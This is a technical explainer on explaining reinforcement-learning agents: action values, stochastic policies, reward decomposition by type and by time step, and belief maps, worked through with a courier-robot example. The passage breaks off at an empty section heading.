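# Explaining reinforcement-learning policies: why an action's value is high and why a policy samples the action it does

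## What do action values and random policies mean, and what would explain them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards those that brought in more, without being shown the right action. This method has produced programs that play board and video games at a superhuman level, and controllers for physical systems such as nuclear fusion reactors. In the more ambitious cases, training produces a large neural network that acts well but contains no readable account of why it acts as it does.

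Explainable reinforcement learning is the attempt to supply that account. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found that researchers have not agreed on how to classify their methods. Many agents score each available action with a Q-value, an estimate of future reward, and many pick their action at random, using probabilities learned in training. A person watching such an agent may want either number explained, but it helps to know first what each one measures, which is not obvious.

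### Rewards, returns and action values

The usual vocabulary is that of the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step the agent observes the state, meaning whatever information it has about its situation, and takes an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for acting: for every state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on,

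$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that arrive later.

Suppose a courier robot has one parcel to deliver, and its only choice is whether to take a short route of two steps or a long route of five. Each step gives a reward of −1, and delivery adds +10. On the second step of the short route, the robot has a 10% chance of slipping, which adds −20, but it still delivers the parcel. The long route has no risk of slipping. To keep the sums simple, we don't discount rewards ($\gamma = 1$).

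A clean trip by the short route returns −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. A trip with a slip returns −12. Nine trips in ten are clean, so the average is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−12) = 6. The long route returns −5 + 10 = 5 every time. These averages are the action values of the two routes. In general, the action value, written $q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. "Expected" means averaged over everything that may happen under the policy, and the symbol for such an average is $\mathbb{E}_\pi$.

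The value 6 is the average return over many deliveries by the short route, and no single trip ever returns that amount.

Action values have a recursive structure, which the Bellman equation expresses. In words: the value of an action is the average, over everything that may happen next, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the agent does after that. In symbols, with $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with reward $r$:

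$$q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\Big(r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, q_\pi(s', a')\Big)$$

Halfway along the short route, the robot has one step left, worth −1 + 10 − 2 = 7 on average. The first step gives a reward of −1, so its value is −1 + 7 = 6, as before. In a longer task, each later value depends on still later ones, and the agent normally stores only the total. A Q-value on its own therefore explains little, so some designers make the agent keep a separate total for each kind of reward, a technique called reward decomposition.

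The total also depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, which is not a property of the environment. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a corridor of five cells in a row, where the walk ends at either end cell and only one of them, the goal, gives a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0$, an agent in the middle cell gets a value of 0 for stepping towards the goal or away from it, because neither step gives an immediate reward. With $\gamma = 1$, both actions have a value of 1, because an agent that steps away can still turn round and reach the goal. The values differ only when $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, they are 0.9 for stepping towards the goal and about 0.73 for stepping away. So an action's value may be high partly because a designer chose a particular discount.

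People new to the subject tend to read a Q-value as a reward. Reddig, Moon and colleagues (2026), who teach an introductory university course on AI, report in *AI Unplugged* that their students often confuse the two. This is an observation from teaching, with no count of how many students make the mistake. They designed a classroom game partly to correct it. Students walk through a grid on the floor in which each cell shows its reward in the centre and the Q-values of the possible moves around the edge. A user who sees "6" beside the short route might likewise think the robot is about to earn 6, when its first reward on either route is −1. A value can be lower or higher than the immediate reward. In one of Sutton and Barto's grids, an agent that moves at random earns 10 by leaving a certain cell, but the cell's value is only 8.8 because the agent lands near an edge, where it is likely to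 bump into the wall and be penalised. Leaving another cell earns 5, and that cell's value is 5.3.

### Three numbers called the Q-value

Writers use "the Q-value" for three different quantities. One is $q_\pi$, the value of an action if the agent carries on with its current policy. Another is $q_*$, the value of the action if the agent behaves as well as possible from then on. Its Bellman equation is the same as the one above, except that the average over the policy's next actions gives way to the best next action:

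$$q_*(s,a) = \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_*(s', a')\Big)$$

Following a given policy can earn much less than playing as well as possible. Sutton and Barto describe a hole of golf where every stroke gives a reward of −1. Standing on the tee is worth −6 to a player who only putts and −3 to a player who uses the best club each time. The courier has no choices left after the first one, so the values are 6 and 5 under any policy. Most tasks involve later choices, so their action values depend on the policy.

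The remaining quantity is the number that the trained agent actually holds, its value estimate, for which textbooks reserve the capital letter $Q$. It is an estimate of $q_\pi$ or of $q_*$, depending on the learning method, and it may be wrong. Q-learning, the best-known method, aims at $q_*$. After each step it moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward just received plus the best estimate available for the next state:

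$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big)$$

Murphy traces this in the corridor, with $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and every estimate starting at 0. The first walk that reaches the goal sets the estimate for the last step to 1. The second walk sets the estimate one cell earlier to 0.9, and the third sets the estimate one cell before that to 0.81. Until then, the agent's estimate for that third move was 0, although its true value was 0.81. An explanation of that 0 should describe the training, because the corridor did not cause it.

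The same can happen to the courier. Suppose that in training it took the short route 50 times and slipped 3 times. Its estimate would then use a slip rate of 6%, giving 8 − 0.06 × 20 = 6.8. Why the short route is worth 6 and why the robot's estimate is 6.8 are separate questions, and luck in training is relevant only to the second.

Two kinds of uncertainty are involved here: chance (aleatoric) uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, and knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty, which comes from the agent's limited experience. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes them by whether they can be reduced. The environment's randomness is irreducible, while the lack of information belongs to a particular stage of learning. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses the example of a coin. The more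 often someone flips it, the better they know its bias, but the next flip is still as random as ever. Similarly, five thousand trips would show that the courier's slip rate is close to 10%, but they wouldn't make the next trip any safer.

### From values to choices

The simplest way to turn values into behaviour is to act greedily, which means taking the action with the highest estimated value. Ties aside, a greedy agent has a deterministic policy, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. The greedy courier takes the short route every day, and the comparison of 6 with 5 explains the choice completely because nothing else affects it.

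A stochastic policy gives each action a probability, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, and then makes a draw, a single random selection from those probabilities. Designers have several reasons for wanting this, exploration during training among them. Murphy sets out two common recipes. An $\varepsilon$-greedy policy takes the greedy action with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and otherwise picks any action at random. A Boltzmann policy grades the probabilities by the scores:

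$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s,a')/\tau\right)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities. With values of 6 and 5 and a temperature of 1, the courier takes the short route 73% of the time and the long route 27%. The split is 88% to 12% at a temperature of 0.5, and 55% to 45% at a temperature of 5.

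Working out a policy's action probabilities requires knowing both the actions' scores and the rule that converts scores into probabilities. In Murphy's comparison, when two actions have scores of 4.9 and 5.1, an $\varepsilon$-greedy policy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ picks them 5% and 95% of the time, while a Boltzmann policy at temperature 1 picks them 45% and 55% of the time. When the scores are 1 and 9, the $\varepsilon$-greedy probabilities are still 5% and 95%, but the Boltzmann policy almost always picks the better action.

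The reason an action's value is high may not explain why the policy chose it, because a Boltzmann policy's probabilities depend only on differences between scores. The +10 for delivery is the main reason the short route's value is high, but the long route earns it too, so it contributes nothing to the 73%. Doubling the delivery reward would raise both values by 10 and leave the probabilities unchanged.

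Some agents separate values from the choice of action even further. Actor-critic methods train an actor, which chooses the actions, alongside a critic, which estimates values. The critic's estimates guide changes to the actor during training, but when the agent acts, the actor's output determines how it acts. The numbers available to show depend on the method. According to Murphy, soft actor-critic learns a stochastic policy and a Q-function. A2C learns a policy and a value for each state (the average of the state's action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities), so it has no separate value estimate for each action. REINFORCE, an older method, learns only a policy.

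Suppose the courier is an actor-critic agent whose critic values the short route at 6 and the other route at 5, while its actor, after too little training, gives the short route a probability of only 40%. A screen that displays the critic's values next to the words "short route preferred" would describe the critic accurately but misstate how the robot chooses. The critic's values help explain how the actor came to be as it is, but whether the two agree in a given state has to be checked case by case. The screen's explanation of the robot's choice is therefore not faithful. A faithful explanation matches what determined the agent's value or choice, however plausible some other explanation may sound. Unfaithfulness is a real risk for post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training without having changed how the agent learned.

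### What a user may be asking

"Why did you take action A?" is the question that Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, expect users to ask first, and they point out that it has several readings. It may ask which features of the situation led to the action, or why the agent passed over the alternatives. Users may also ask what the agent is working to achieve, or what would have to change for it to act differently. With values and random policies in view, four questions need separate answers:

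- Why is the value high? Someone sees the 6 beside the short route and wants to know where it comes from, and perhaps whether to believe it.
- Why does this action have this probability? The answer has to mention the other route, and the rule that turned scores into percentages.
- Why did this action come up in the draw? On Tuesday the robot took the long route, which had a 27% chance. The question is about Tuesday.
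- What will follow? The user wants to know what the robot is going to do and what may happen to it on the way, slips included.

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. To illustrate how researchers might test an explanation, Gyevnar and Towers imagine a small computer game in which people study pictures of a soldier's Q-values and then predict the soldier's next move. In their formal statement of the task, the policy gives one action per state, and the test makes sense for such an agent. But even a person who understood the Boltzmann courier completely would predict "short" every time and be right on only 73% of days.

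Someone who asks what would have to change wants a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different. The greedy courier would take the long route if the chance of a slip were above 15%. The same change would only make the Boltzmann courier less likely to take the short route. At a slip rate of 20%, the short route's value falls to 4 and its probability to 27%, so the robot would still take it on roughly one day in four.

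Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, classify explanations differently, by whether they explain behaviour, outcomes or predictions. Behaviour is the agent's decision to take a particular action in a given situation. Outcomes are the measurable consequences of that behaviour, above all the expected return. Predictions are estimates of outcomes, made by either the agent or an outside observer.

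Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs, each giving a direction and a distance to the destination. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, so the sign's direction explains the car's behaviour. The sign doesn't affect the outcome, because a left turn would have led to the destination by an equally long route. The car ignores the distances, but an onlooker would use them to predict how far it has left to go. On this scheme, a question about the courier's true 6 is about an outcome, and one about the 6.8 in its memory is about a prediction. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work often conflated these targets, and they treat each one separately using Shapley values, which divide credit among features of the state.

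The random draw of an action fits this scheme less well. The definition of behaviour refers to a decision to take a particular action, but the analysis that follows explains $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of the action. That is enough for a deterministic policy, but for a stochastic one it explains only the 27%, not why the action was drawn. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) lists the agent's own computations as a source of uncertainty, alongside chance and limited knowledge, and the draw seems to belong in that category. The courier robot took the long route on Tuesday because of a random number it generated, not because of a slippery floor or too little experience.

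## Which rewards make an action's value high, and when do they arrive?

The courier's short route has a value of 6, which adds together different types of rewards that arrive at different times. Reward decomposition splits this value by type of reward, and more recent methods split it by time step.

### Why the parts add up exactly

A split by kind needs a reward that is itself a sum. The courier's reward has three types: +10 for delivery, −1 per step for time, and −20 for the damage from a slip. The return of any trip is therefore a delivery return plus a time return plus a damage return. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages (a rule known as linearity of expectation), so the action value splits in the same way. With $c$ running over the reward types:

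$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \sum_c R^{c}_{t+k+1} \,\Big|\, S_t = s,\ A_t = a\Big) = \sum_c q^{c}_\pi(s,a)$$

Here $q^c_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from rewards of type $c$ alone. The short route's value is 10 − 2 − 2 and the long route's is 10 − 5 + 0.

The rule holds even when the parts depend on one another. If every slip also added a few steps to the courier's trip, days with more damage would also take longer, but the averages would still add up. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove the result for weighted sums too. They note that weighted sums are less restrictive than they look, because each type of reward can be as complicated a function of the state as the designer likes. The one condition is that every part must measure the return of the same policy,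 which is easy to violate.

### Learning one value per reward type

The idea began as a way to build agents, not to explain them. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from subagents, each with its own reward function and Q-values. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. They found that the agent reaches the best overall policy if the subagents learn with Sarsa, which updates each estimate using the action the whole agent takes next, but ends up with a worse policy if each subagent runs Q-learning on its own reward.

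The trouble comes from the maximum in the Q-learning update. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the best action comes next, but a subagent with a single kind of reward assumes that the best action *for that reward* comes next, and these assumptions can contradict each other. Suppose the courier first has to lift the parcel, at no cost, and then chooses its route. Lifting is worth 6, because the short route follows. Separate Q-learners would set the time part at −2, as if the short route came next, and the damage part at 0, as if the long route did. With 10 for delivery that makes 8, and neither route averages 8. In general,

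$$\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a') \;\le\; \sum_c \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$$

and the two sides are equal only if a single action is best for every reward type.

In 2019 Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, adapted an older multi-agent algorithm to remove the contradiction. After each step the agent receives a separate reward $r_c$ for each type. It first finds the next action with the highest total, $a^+$, and then uses that one action in the update of every part:

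$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a'), \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+) - Q_c(s,a)\Big)$$

Summed over all the types, these updates exactly equal the ordinary Q-learning update for the total, so the agent learns to act as it would without the decomposition. The method is called decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ.

Proving that each part also ends up correct is harder. A part's target depends on an action that the other parts help to select, so the usual convergence proof does not apply early in training. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that it does apply after a finite number of updates, and that every part then converges to its true value under the optimal policy. Their theorem covers agents that store their values in a table, while the evidence for neural networks is only experimental.

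Part of that evidence comes from Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure. The researchers compared drQ with a Sarsa version and with the hybrid reward architecture, an earlier method in which every part takes its own maximum. drQ and the Sarsa version learned the best policy, and their parts came very close to the exact values. The hybrid agent would reach the cell directly below the treasure, turn right into a wall and stay there until the episode ended. Its separate values showed why it stayed. Taking the treasure ends the episode, so the gold part gave credit only to moves that kept the episode going, as if the agent would fetch the gold later. The treasure part gave those same moves credit for taking the treasure later, but the agent never collected either.

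The Sarsa version avoids this error, but its values include the effects of the random moves the agent makes while exploring. If the agent acts greedily after training, those values describe a policy it no longer follows, so drQ is the better choice. The Sarsa version is better for an agent that keeps choosing at random, because the update should then use an action drawn from the policy. For example, the courier with a Boltzmann policy at temperature 1 takes the long route on 27% of days, so lifting the parcel is worth only about 5.7: 10 for delivery, −2.8 for time and −1.5 for damage.

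MacGlashan and colleagues extended the split to actor-critic agents by giving the critic one output per reward type. Their main test case was soft actor-critic, which adds to the reward a bonus for keeping the policy random. They treated this bonus as one more reward type, because otherwise the parts would not add up to the value the actor learns from.

Soft actor-critic also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating values. Taking the lower estimate separately for each part repeats the hybrid architecture's mistake in the opposite direction, because the sum of the separate minima can be too low. The first version of the method did this and performed clearly worse than the ordinary algorithm across eight control tasks. The researchers then took all the parts from whichever critic had the lower total, and changed how training balances the parts. With both changes,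 the agent did slightly better overall than the ordinary one, though its scores varied more.

### Comparing two actions

The parts explain why a value is high. To explain why one action has a higher value than another, Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, proposed in 2018 to subtract them. A reward difference explanation is the list of differences, one for each type:

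$$\Delta_c(s, a_1, a_2) = Q_c(s, a_1) - Q_c(s, a_2)$$

For the courier's two routes it is the last column here:

| Reward type | Short route | Long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Time | −2 | −5 | +3 |
| Damage | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | +1 |

With many reward types the list becomes long, so Erwig and colleagues also defined a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Let $d$ be the total size of the negative differences. Then

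$$\text{MSX}^+ = \text{the smallest set } M \text{ of types with } \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) > d$$

A program can find the set by adding advantages from the largest down until their sum passes $d$. For the courier, $d$ is 2 because of the damage, and the advantage for saved time is 3, so the set contains only saved time.

Juozapaitis and colleagues added a second set, MSX⁻, to show why every advantage in MSX⁺ is needed. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs the sum of the advantages in MSX⁺ after the smallest advantage is removed. In the courier example, removing the only advantage leaves a sum of zero, which the damage of 2 outweighs. A user would therefore see "time" as the advantage and "damage" as the disadvantage. If an action is at least as good on every reward type, both sets are empty.

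The 2018 test used a grid with eight fruits to collect and random lightning that ends the game, which makes nine reward types. In one state the agent preferred right to left, and the advantage of going right for one fruit (0.14) was enough to outweigh all the expected losses (about 0.12). Explaining why it preferred right to up took three fruits, whose advantages summed to 0.22 against losses of 0.20. Over all pairs of actions, one reward type was enough in the vast majority of cases. This is encouraging, but the reward types in this game were mostly interchangeable fruits at different distances, and a task with real conflicts between aims might need longer lists of reward types. Both kinds of explanation are still in use. Saulières counts ten works that explain an action by the rewards expected from it, with reward decomposition prominent among them, and *Explainable AI for Next-Generation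 Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey for communications engineers, presents both as tools for that field.

A minimal sufficient explanation establishes which action has the higher value. That settles the matter for a greedy agent, but a Boltzmann policy also depends on the size of the gap. Dividing the policy's formula for one action by its formula for the other gives

$$\ln \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi(a_2 \mid s)} = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_c \Delta_c(s, a_1, a_2)$$

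so each difference, divided by the temperature, is that reward type's contribution to the logarithm of the odds. At a temperature of 1, the courier's +3 and −2 leave +1, which means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or 73%. Without the damage the odds would be 20 to 1, or 95%. "Time" is a sufficient reason for the preference, but anyone explaining the 73% has to mention damage too.

Juozapaitis and colleagues used these comparisons to study an agent trained on Lunar Lander, a simulation of a spacecraft landing. The simulation's designers had added shaping rewards, which are small rewards for intermediate progress such as slowing down. They found that these rewards governed nearly all of the agent's decisions, even close to the ground, where the risk of crashing should have mattered most. MacGlashan and colleagues found the same heavy reliance with a different algorithm and a different measure. Their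 "influence" score, which is for continuous actions such as how hard to fire an engine, measures how much the preferred adjustment to an action would change if one reward type were absent. A part of the value can be large and still have almost no influence if the agent receives that reward whatever it does, as with the courier's delivery reward.

Keeping the parts of a value separate also shows how the choice would change if they were weighted differently. If damage counted double, the short route would be worth 10 − 2 − 4 = 4 and the greedy courier would switch to the long one. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) does this for footballers' decisions by first estimating the expected tactical gains, then letting an analyst change their weights and see how the ranking of actions changes. But the new ranking assumes that later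 behaviour stays the same. As MacGlashan and colleagues warn, it does not show what the agent would do if it were retrained with the new weights. This makes no difference for the courier, which has no later choices.

### When the rewards arrive

Two actions can have similar values even when their expected rewards differ in size and timing. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone with two paths. One has a coin worth 1 point at each of four successive steps, and the other has a single chest worth 4 points at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values are 3.52 and 3.26. The paper's method, temporal reward decomposition, replaces each value with a list of the discounted rewards expected at each of the next $N$ steps, plus a final entry for all later rewards. The list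 for the coin path is 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, and the list for the chest path is 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26. Each list adds up to the action's value by the same linearity rule as before.

The courier's short route gives rewards of −1 and 7, and the long route gives −1, −1, −1, −1 and 9. Compared with the long route, the short route is ahead by 8 at the second step and by 1 at each of the third and fourth, but behind by 9 at the fifth.

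To learn such a list, the agent's network needs $N+1$ outputs per action instead of one. Number them from 0, and let $a^+$ again be the next action with the highest total. The training targets are

$$y_0 = r, \qquad y_i = \gamma\, Q_{i-1}(s',a^+) \ \text{ for } 1 \le i < N, \qquad y_N = \gamma\big(Q_{N-1}(s',a^+) + Q_N(s',a^+)\big)$$

and the loss is the mean squared difference between outputs and targets, entry by entry. The logic is a shift by one place. The reward three steps from now will be two steps away once the agent has moved, so the third entry here learns from the second entry there. Towers and colleagues also tried training only the sum, with the ordinary loss, and the entries did not come out right. This is to be expected, since many different lists have the same sum. When the horizon is long, one output can cover several steps: six outputs of five steps each reach as far as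 thirty single ones.

The method was tested on three Atari games, Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. New agents were trained with the help of existing ones, first on recorded play and then in the game. They matched the originals, scoring 399, 1,444 and 2,756 in one configuration, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433. Training ran about 10% slower. In Space Invaders, the entries showed a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the player can shoot. Early rewards appeared as sharp peaks, while later ones were spread over several steps. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the comparison between firing and waiting showed one spike in each direction and no further difference, so waiting only delayed the reward.

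Each entry in such a chart is an average, just as the total is. The 7 for the courier's second step averages the two possible rewards, 9 and, after a slip, −11. An entry can't generally be read as a probability, though it could be in the Atari tests, where rewards were nearly always 0 or 1. The charts also have a limited horizon. These agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and a list of 40 steps, with all value beyond the fortieth step combined in a single final entry. For an agent that earns reward at a steady rate forever, that entry would contain about two thirds of the value.

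Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, leave the agent as it is and train a separate explainer for its policy. They also replace the reward with any outcome $o$ that a user cares about, and define the expected future outcome after $h$ steps:

$$O_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big(o(S_h, A_h, S_{h+1}) \mid S_0 = s,\ A_0 = a\big)$$

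If the outcome is an event, such as running out of fuel, $O_h^\pi$ is the probability that it happens at that step. The explainer does not learn these numbers directly. It learns the expected total over the first step, the first two steps, and so on up to a fixed horizon. For a total over $h$ steps, the update moves the estimate towards the outcome just observed plus the discounted total over $h-1$ steps from the next state, using an action drawn from the policy. Subtracting neighbouring totals, and undoing the discount, then gives each step:

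$$O_h^\pi(s,a) = \frac{Q_{h+1}^\pi(s,a) - Q_h^\pi(s,a)}{\gamma^h}, \qquad Q_0^\pi = 0$$

For the courier's short route the totals are −1 and 6, so the second step is worth 6 − (−1) = 7. Ruggeri and colleagues prefer this indirect method because learning the single steps from whole recorded trips would require trips made under the policy, and those rarely include the actions the policy avoids. The one-place shift in the loss that Towers and colleagues use is another way to avoid the same problem.

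The experiment used a simulated taxi with a limited tank. Traffic stops the taxi from moving on 10% of attempts, but it still burns fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the explainer predicted a pickup at step 4 or 5, a drop-off around step 9 or 10, and probably no refuelling. With 9 units, it predicted refuelling first and no pickup until step 18. A user can see from these predictions that the threshold for refuelling first lies between 9 and 10 units, which the taxi's total values would not show.

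The predicted probabilities had mean squared errors below 0.001 for every event when compared with exact calculations. The researchers conclude that the explanations are reliable, but the worst cases give reason for doubt. The largest errors averaged between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the event, for actions the taxi chose, and reached 0.78 for actions it did not choose. Any answer to "why not the other action?" relies on predictions for actions the taxi did not choose, so a low average error is weak evidence that an explanation for a single state is accurate.

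The two splits can also be combined, as Ruggeri and colleagues show for rewards with several parts, and discounting makes this useful. With $\gamma = 0.9$, delivery is worth 9 by the short route and 6.6 by the long one. The reward difference explanation is now +2.4 for delivery, +2.2 for time and −1.8 for damage. Delivery has become the main reason for the short route, although both routes are certain to deliver the same parcel. Only the split by time shows that the advantage comes from delivering at the second step instead of the fifth.

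### Limits and replies

Someone has to name the reward types before an agent can learn them. Often the names already exist in the code, and *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system in which a language model reads the reward function, identifies its components and rewrites it to return them separately. But most robot tasks give a single reward for success, as Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, so they redesigned the reward around properties of objects. A robot arm that had to pick up cubes in a set order of colours got one reward for the right shape and another for the right colour. In one scene it chose a blue cube over a red one because an advantage of 0.54 for colour outweighed a disadvantage of 0.23 for shape. This explanation applies to an agent trained on the new reward, so it can't explain the choices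 of a robot already trained on success alone.

Another approach is to let the agent find the reward types itself. In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gave an agent only the total reward and had it learn two or three parts. The total does not determine the split. The courier's 6, for example, could be split into two parts of 3, which would explain nothing. Their training therefore includes a term that pushes the parts to favour different actions. In Seaquest, a submarine scores by shooting sharks and rescuing divers. One part rose near the surface, where the submarine unloads divers and takes on oxygen, and the other rose when it shot sharks. An agent that followed only the shark part soon ran out of oxygen. On the six games they tested, the method also learned better than the strong agent it was built on. But the parts come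 without labels, so a person has to watch the game and decide what each one stands for, and that judgement may be wrong even when the parts add up to the correct total.

Tasks with one rare reward are even harder to explain. If a chess program earns 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, a chart of its value by reward type has only one bar, and splitting the value by time adds only an estimate of when the game will end. A user could also ask for forecasts of events, as in the taxi experiment, such as the chance of losing the queen within ten moves. Such a forecast describes what follows from an action, but it doesn't show that the event contributed to the agent's value unless the reward depends on it.

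Operators may not want to retrain a controller that already works. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) therefore learns how an action's value divides among reward types after the policy has been trained. It runs the policy, which may be stochastic, in a simulator on recorded network conditions, adds up the later rewards of each type, and trains a separate network to predict these sums. Some runs begin with an action the policy would not have taken, so that the network can also predict the results of alternatives. In a video-streaming example, the controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another that looked almost the same. The predicted rewards indicated a risk of stalling only in the first state, whereas a standard method for finding important inputs picked out the same inputs in both. The predictor was more accurate than the two sampling methods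 it was compared with, and took under 10 milliseconds to produce a result. The method needs a simulator and rewards at nearly every step.

It also explains an action's true value rather than the agent's estimate of it. The courier that slipped on 3 of 50 training trips estimates a value of 6.8. If it had learned a separate value for each reward type, those values would be 10, −2 and −1.2, which add up to its estimate. A predictor trained on enough fresh runs would give 10, −2 and −2, which add up to the true value of 6. The second list is more useful to an operator who wants to know what will happen. The first list faithfully explains why the robot chose as it did, and it may help to show where an estimate has gone wrong.

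Neither list shows how the robot earns or loses anything. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar complaint, that the parts do not show which aspects of the state produced them. A damage value of −2 could mean a 10% chance of losing 20 or a certain loss of 2 from a scrape. The split by time places the damage at the second step but does not show where the robot will be then. A belief map adds this by recording the states the robot expects to pass through.

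## Which future does the agent expect when it values an action highly?

A Q-learning agent stores one number for each action and no description of what comes next. Asking what the agent expects therefore means asking which future states supplied the rewards in that number. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that in general nobody can recover those states from a trained agent's values. They propose a belief map, which the agent must build while it learns.

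### Two futures with the same value

The proof uses a small decision chain. An agent starting in state $s_0$ can take either of two paths, each with a value of 2. Both paths are optimal, so two agents can have identical, correct Q-values even though they will follow different paths and visit different states.

The same is true of the courier if the chance of a slip is exactly 15%. Suppose again that it lifts the parcel without a penalty and then chooses a route. The short route is now worth 8 − 0.15 × 20 = 5, the same as the long one, so lifting is worth 5 as well. All three values are 5 whether the robot always takes the short route, always takes the long route, or tosses a coin, although a robot that always takes the short route will slip on about one day in seven and one that always takes the long route will never slip.

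According to the paper's abstract, general post-hoc methods for this kind of explanation are impossible in traditional reinforcement learning. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that a single counterexample shows only that recovery sometimes fails. That seems right, since the theorem rules out a method that works for every agent, and the proof needs at least two optimal policies. Ties between optimal policies are common in grid worlds, where going up and then right is often worth as much as going right and then up, but they may be rare in tasks with finely graded rewards.

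If no actions tie for the highest value, the values determine what a greedy agent will do in each state. To predict what will happen to the agent, an observer also has to know how the environment responds, because an average such as the courier's 6 does not show how likely a slip is. Someone who has a simulator and the policy, including its rule for breaking ties, can run the agent and watch where it goes instead of predicting its actions and their outcomes from the values.

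### What else a trained agent gives away

The theorem concerns values learned for one reward, but we can learn much more from an agent that can pursue many goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, its policy alone determines an approximate model of its environment. The paper's algorithm offers the agent two incompatible goals and records which one it pursues.

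For example, someone could tell a more versatile courier either to press a green button and then slip at most $k$ times in the next hundred short trips, or to press a red button and then slip more than $k$ times. A competent robot would switch from red to green at about $k = 10$, which gives away the slip rate. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ the recovered one, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

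where $n$ is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and $\delta$ limits how far its success rate falls below the best possible. With $P = 0.1$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0$, the error is at most about 0.04. The ordinary courier has only one goal, and its preference for the short route reveals only that its estimated slip rate is below 15%. Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of an agent concerned only with the very next state reveals nothing useful about these probabilities. Their results assume a deterministic policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main one to agents that choose at random, but the recovered model is less accurate.

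A neural network also contains much more than the values it outputs. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent had no explicit model of the game. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity which squares the agent would later step onto, and from which side. Other probes predicted where it would push the boxes. All of them did far better than probes given only the board.

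The researchers then added the probes' directions to the network's activity, to make the agent represent a longer path than the one it would normally take. At the network's last layer, this made the agent walk the longer path in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the longer way in 80.6%. Randomly initialised probes achieved 27.8% and 4.1%. So, at least for this agent, researchers can recover an intended future after training, using evidence that the theorem does not cover. Bush and colleagues leave open whether ordinary agents in ordinary environments learn to plan.

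### How the agent keeps a belief map

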